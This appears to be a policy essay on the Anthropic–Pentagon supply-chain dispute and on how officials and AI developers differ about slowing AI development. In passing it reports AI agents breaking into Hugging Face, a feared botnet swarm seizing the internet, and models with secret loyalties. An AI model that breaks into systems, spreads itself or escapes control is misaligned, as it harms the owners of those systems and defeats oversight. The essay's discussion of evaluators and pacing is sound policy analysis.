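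The majority's reading of "manipulate" matters well beyond this case because it includes arranging or controlling how a system works, which every developer does when it trains a model. Anthropic argues that the law would then reach "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That is somewhat exaggerated, since the secretary must still find a national security risk. But if a company trained its military models to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend to prevent coups, a secretary who considered a disputed order lawful could perhaps call that training a supply chain risk.

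The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms, not for its views on AI safety. Michael's memo casts some doubt on this, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Scientific American also reported that, before the break, a senior official had told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

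For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but this ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear it. Morse's evidence is limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

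### How former officials intervened

In March, 22 former senior military officials asked a court to block the designation and warned of disruption to operations. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, Newsday reports. Former officials and experts also responded to the designation by asking Congress for rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Three groups of former officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed on 12 March, former national security officials filed on 16 March, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology on 22 April. Panetta and other former security officials also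 supported the request for a rehearing in October, claiming that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global advantage in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The institute filed its brief, which took a side in the dispute, eight days before it opened its survey of national security practitioners. The survey asked about red lines on lethal force and mass surveillance, the two subjects of the dispute. That doesn't make the answers less sincere, but respondents who knew about the brief might have guessed what the institute hoped to hear.

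The former service secretaries focused on the punishment. According to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026), they called it unprecedented and dangerous for civilian leaders to label an American company a security risk, and to warn others away from it, for reasons other than national security. The armed forces can't build the best models themselves, so they need companies to want their business. A start-up that sees a rival lose unrelated customers over a contract dispute may decide that defence work isn't worth it.

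Punishment could also make the remaining suppliers less honest. Suppose a company finds that its targeting model confuses ambulances with lorries in heavy rain. The department needs to hear about this quickly, just as a captain needs to hear bad news fast under the submarine veteran's rule. But a company that has seen how Anthropic was treated may worry that admitting a weakness will look like refusing a lawful mission.

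These people do not necessarily all support Anthropic's two limits. They could think the company was wrong to refuse and still object to Hegseth's response. In their own brief, 149 former judges pointed out that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reports. Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, likewise accept that the department has substantial power over its supply chain, but argue that Congress set out how it must use that power.

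The docket shows only one outside brief for the department, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" leaves commanders unsure whether an essential system will work. The department had its own lawyers to defend it, so sympathetic retired officers had less reason to file. The lack of briefs from former officials on this side therefore doesn't mean that few of them agree with him.

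### Reliability, law and authority

The quarrel mixes up whether Claude is good enough for these jobs, whether the jobs are legal, and who gets to decide.

Anthropic's refusal over weapons has strong military support. Shanahan's objection to using current language models in fully autonomous lethal weapons is much the same as Amodei's. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write, as a lesson from the Pentagon's first military AI systems, that algorithms fail where the data is worst, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. Those conditions are typical of a battlefield. Hegseth did not dispute the point with Amodei.

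Anthropic may know better than anyone how often its model fails, but how much failure is acceptable depends on the job. Misidentifying one target in 100 might be tolerable when a ship is defending itself against a swarm of drones in open water, but terrible in a crowded city. Weighing those errors against the lives of a crew is a military judgment, and the people who make it should answer to elected leaders.

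A government promise to limit itself to "all lawful uses" could have left both of Anthropic's objections unmet. The United States had no general ban on autonomous weapons when the two sides were negotiating, and Amodei conceded that some of the surveillance he feared might be legal. The promise is also hard for outsiders to check, because the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a secret programme may never come before a judge.

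The two sides disagree less about who should make military decisions than their language implies. Amodei accepts in his statement that the department, not a private company, makes them. Hegseth mainly argues that voters elected the president, not Anthropic's executives. That is a good reason for a company not to interfere in operations, but it doesn't oblige the company to sell a product for every purpose. A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no other vendor, and Hegseth himself said he had many.

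An official can agree with Anthropic that Claude isn't fit for autonomous weapons and with Hegseth that the department should make the final decision. That official might want the company to put its test results in writing, the department to take responsibility for any use that goes against those results, and either side to be free to end the contract. None of this would require calling the company a threat to national security.

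That compromise works less well for surveillance. The department has a claim to the final decision on weapons because it is an expert on them and its own people suffer when they fail. It has no comparable claim when it watches Americans, because they need protection from the department itself. Congress could provide that protection by prohibiting mass surveillance. The phrase "all lawful uses" would then exclude such surveillance, and Anthropic would no longer need its own clause.

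### The public limits that exist

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It says designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then selects individual targets itself. Most new systems of this kind need realistic testing and two reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

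So the department could follow its directive and still field the kind of weapon that Anthropic refused to support. The directive is also only department policy, and the update that Trump ordered in June, due by early September, didn't need a vote in Congress. If Anthropic relied on the directive for protection, it would be trusting the same official who demanded that it drop its contractual limits.

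A statute would last longer. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would write limits on both disputed uses into law, and just over half of the surveyed practitioners supported such limits. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting would help officials judge whether a model is reliable enough, which they can't do if they never hear about its failures.

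In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not undermine the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But that protects only the last step. A president could still give the order after an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. Shanahan and Reiner point out that the military is bringing AI into the sensing, warning and advice that come before a decision, and they want people to watch this closely.

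These limits all concern particular uses, and none would stop a company from building a superintelligence or the Pentagon from buying one. If the Pentagon used one to plan a war, it could satisfy the directive by having officers sign every strike order, even if the officers could no longer check the orders.

Congress came closer to the subject in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must propose a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and for reducing the risks. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and assess what rivals such as China are doing. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The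 committee can recommend limits but can't impose them, and since the Pentagon's own leaders run it, it seems unlikely to propose letting anyone outside the department overrule them.

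## Where officials and AI developers agree and differ

Anthropic and the Pentagon are opponents in court, but Dario Amodei and Pete Hegseth both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree about how fast to develop it. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development, which puts them closer to some of the retired officials who signed petitions than to the Pentagon's current leaders. On most other points, developers and officials are closer than their public arguments suggest. They seem further apart partly because people are answering different questions.

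### What developers have asked for

Employees organised first, when staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, almost one in four, withheld their names. Some may just value their privacy, but others probably worried about their jobs, as serving officials do.

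OpenAI backed the idea as a company, in a statement reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The company committed itself to very little, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of developing AI quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities.

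Amodei (2026) removed the "may" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing on 12 September that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which specialists call recursive self-improvement. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

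Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he expects that spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for delay than most officials have offered, because it explains what researchers would do with the time.

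Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then try to bring in authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his proposals into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

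Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, said on 22 November that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and urged the industry to reject a "handover of society" to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He was reacting to news that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, though Common Dreams notes that the proof was still unverified. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he expects AI to automate AI research soon, because he considers that research much less demanding than such a proof. But he also lists experimentation among the things AI still has to master, and AI research consists largely of experiments.

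Wang proposed no clear remedy in his post. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang added the next day that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to use "the vast majority" of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. A company with a million chips could do that and still use 100,000 of them to build better AI.

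### Slowing down together

The American companies face much the same dilemma as two countries racing towards superintelligence. Unlike rival states, they share a government that could hold them all to the same rule. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination.

Altman doesn't think OpenAI needs to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before it starts. He has also promised to admit independent evaluators. The two men may be talking about different measures. A company that admits evaluators loses little if its rivals don't, whereas one that slows down alone could lose its lead. Voluntary promises will probably lead companies to admit evaluators, but are much less likely to make them slow down.

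### Which threat comes first

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries first, while both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down are about AI systems themselves. This difference does not necessarily mean that officials and developers in general disagree about whether the main danger comes from people or from AI.

But the survey asked about threats to American national security, which brings enemies to mind. Amodei also puts adversaries first when the topic makes them relevant. In late July he responded to a public letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with concerns much like those security officials might raise. Willison (2026) reports that he emphasised authoritarian governments building better models than America's, and the use of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

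Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the survey closed just before the Hugging Face attack became public. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from people's professions and how much from the two months between the survey and the essay.

AI experts are also concerned about national security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey led by MIT researchers in which more than 200 AI experts named national security as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI over the next five years.

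### What losing control means to each group

One practitioner feared "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and losing human skills in the meantime, which would be a slow loss of control. Wang worries mainly about a much more dramatic risk, an AI a thousand times more capable than people. But his objection to handing society over to AI is close to the practitioner's fear, and it applies even if the AI never rebels.

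Amodei's botnet falls between the two. People might struggle for months to remove it from the world's computers, but most of them would survive. It would probably be a "bounded" loss of control on the severity scales that Stix and colleagues proposed.

Many practitioners must have had in mind a loss of control that humanity could survive. Eighty-seven percent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or more, and more than half put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 percent gave both answers. They must think that fewer than one in ten losses of control would lead to extinction, even over decades.

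So at least a third of these practitioners could agree with Amodei that the swarm he describes is a real danger and still think Browne is wrong to compare superintelligence with nuclear war. The institute did not ask them what kind of failure they were imagining, which would have been more informative than asking for another probability.

### The chance of extinction

AI researchers have given higher estimates in surveys than the practitioners did, but the two groups were estimating different things, so the gap does not necessarily mean that researchers are more worried. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 published researchers, the median answer to the main question about catastrophe was 5 percent, while the practitioners' answers were mostly below 1 percent.

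| Who answered | What they estimated | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners, 2026 | AI causing human extinction | 50 years | Most below 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | Median 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wiping out humanity | Not stated | 10–20% |

Someone who expects AI to take permanent control of the world but keep people alive would give a high number in the researchers' survey and a low one in the practitioners' survey. The researchers' question also set no deadline, and they answered it three years earlier, before most of the events that now worry Amodei.

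The wording of the question also affected the researchers' answers. When AI Impacts asked others in the sample about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent instead of 5. These medians are inconsistent, since one cause of a disaster can't be more likely than the disaster from all causes. Mentioning control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind. If a few words can double the median within one profession, a gap between 5 percent and less than 1 percent is weak evidence that researchers and officials disagree. It does suggest that practitioners aren't more worried about extinction than researchers are.

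Hinton, who is a scientist and no longer works for a developer, gives his own estimate of the risk, according to Common Dreams. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small, so he objects to treating the odds as fixed. He could therefore accept Hinton's estimate as a warning about careless development and the practitioners' estimate as a description of careful development.

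Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this happy outcome more than he argues for it. That seems a fair criticism of the November essay's opening. Amodei is right that choices affect the risk, but even good choices may leave it only slightly less terrible.

### Who should check

Officials and developers agree most clearly that people outside the companies should test their systems. Practitioners had complained that the government can't do this testing itself. Amodei wants evaluators from organisations such as METR to work inside each company with access much like an employee's, so that they can see how a model is trained as well as how it behaves once finished. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. Such access would also help a defence ministry worried that a model might have secret loyalties.

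Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have state authority and can usually get a bank to change what it is doing. METR has no such authority, and a company that admits it voluntarily can also make it leave. Amodei recognises part of this problem and wants governments to require evaluators by law.

Even a legal requirement wouldn't fully address the practitioners' concerns. If evaluators reported only to the company and the public, the Pentagon would still rely on other people's judgment, though at least not the seller's. Officials also need to know how a model performs on a battlefield or with classified data, which nobody inside a laboratory can tell them. An evaluator may find that a model is generally honest and obedient without learning either of these things.

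### Who has to prove what

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Browne instead puts the burden of proof on the builders. If the evidence stayed as ambiguous as it is today for another ten years, Amodei's rule would allow Anthropic to continue carefully, while Browne's would not have allowed it to start.

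The two rules also differ in who decides. Under Amodei's, his company would decide whether safe development had turned out to be impossible, after investing everything it has in the belief that it is possible. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Mullen signed, scientists and the public would have to be satisfied. Evaluators and legislation could narrow this difference by giving someone else the power to stop Anthropic. The main question would then be whether a stop order required proof of danger or only a lack of proof of safety.

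Much of Amodei's case against a pause rests on an argument Meink and Stanley also make, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers could gain their extra time without giving up America's lead. For this to work, the lead must be at least as long as the delay, or China must slow down too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. Points can't be converted into months, but after shrinking this much, the gap doesn't look large enough to allow a two-year delay.

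Amodei proposes that the United States keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China on safety. The controls might preserve America's lead, but they might also persuade China's leaders that America wants a slowdown only because it is ahead, which would make them reluctant to join. Practitioners wanted arms control but didn't expect much from it, and they seem to share some of this doubt.

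### Training, money and people who cross over

The remaining differences may come from the two groups' work. Officials are trained to plan against hostile people and answer to a chain of command, so they look for an enemy and then for the person who gave the order. Developers regularly see models do things nobody asked for, and they profit from selling those models. They therefore probably understand misalignment better than officials do, but also have more reason to play it down.

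The second half of that prediction hasn't proved very accurate. Amodei, Altman and Wang have all publicly described dangers in the kind of product they sell. Critics answer that frightening claims advertise how powerful the product is. Perhaps they do, but if reassurance and alarm both count as signs of greed, greed explains neither. It makes more sense to look at what the companies have given up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and Wang says Meta delayed a model called Muse for months. Those are real sacrifices, though small ones for companies that hope to transform the world economy.

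Wang's career fits the idea that a job influences what people propose more than what they fear. He helped write the plan for deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and he now runs the sort of project that another country might want to sabotage. Loss of control was one of the dangers in the paper and is the main one in his 2026 post, so the new job doesn't seem to have made him less afraid. His remedy has changed more, from relying on states and their threats to talking mostly about what the industry should do differently. One man's career can't establish a pattern, particularly since he had two co-authors in 2025.

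Shanahan shares Anthropic's doubts about language models in autonomous weapons, and he formed them by deploying military AI rather than selling it. This supports the part of the explanation about knowledge, because an officer who has seen algorithms fail on bad data can reach the same view as an engineer who has seen the same failures in a laboratory.

Paul Nakasone, a retired army general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI presented him chiefly as a cybersecurity expert, and his appointment shows that the company thought it lacked that expertise. Whether he thinks anyone can control a superintelligence can't be inferred from the appointment, and his public statements are harder to interpret because he has a duty to the company as a director.

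Discussion of AI alignment has also spread from AI developers to defence analysts. In March 2026, CNAS's *Off Target* treated alignment as a national security problem, which a Washington defence think tank would have been unlikely to do a few years earlier.

### Captured officials and ignorant officials

Some practitioners worried that officials who depend on companies would end up serving those companies' interests. One described a government that was "increasingly solely reliant on major tech companies" and paying exorbitant prices. Others preferred that government and industry exchange information, rather than start a "Manhattan Project" that would tie the state to a few firms.

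Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar charge against Amodei. Karpf agrees with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a rule that makes everyone slow down.

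Amodei can reply that his speed limit would apply to Anthropic too, and that he is asking for legislation and outside evaluators instead of trust. That is a good answer to the charge that he wants no supervision, but it doesn't fully answer Karpf, because a strict rule can still suit the company that proposed it. If compliance needs a staff of 200, a firm with thousands of employees can manage it more easily than a start-up. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supports independent evaluators but adds that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He has commercial reasons to say so, but officials who worry about concentrated power should still check whether any safety law would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. If only two remained, it would be easier for one of them to control its government.

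The opposite complaint is that officials don't understand AI well enough to govern it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Many practitioners would agree. One wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", meaning it hadn't grasped how fast capabilities were about to grow.

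Ninety-three percent of the practitioners said they had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and most said they used AI tools several times a week. But IST recruited them partly because they knew about AI, so their experience doesn't show how much the colleagues they criticise know.

A stronger reply is that officials know things developers don't. One practitioner complained that companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it couldn't know how often Claude failed on classified tasks. Developers, in turn, know how a model behaved in training. If officials have to take the company's word for that, and the company never hears what happened when a tired analyst used the model during a war, both will misjudge the system.

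### Disagreement inside each group

Officials disagree with each other more than the average official disagrees with the average developer. Browne wants to ban superintelligence, and Hegseth wants the military to have every new commercial model within 30 days. Amodei's position is between theirs. The practitioners who commented in the survey were just as divided. One thought that leaders' attention to risk "limits our ability to innovate", while another saw AI "getting more powerful and dangerous sooner" than expected. Some wanted to win the AI race, and others would have moved money into arms control even if it meant less capable AI.

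In public, the heads of the AI companies are closer together. Most of those who responded to Amodei accepted that the pace should slow, but they differ over who should enforce this. Amodei wants a binding law, Altman wants to begin without waiting for one, and Wang has not said that any government should intervene. They may also disagree about what "pacing" means, since it can refer to anything from two weeks of paused training to a legal limit on how much of its own research an AI system may do.

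Researchers disagree more openly. In a survey by AI Impacts, between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave it a lower chance. Sceptics outside the companies go further. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and sees the danger in the people who control today's software.
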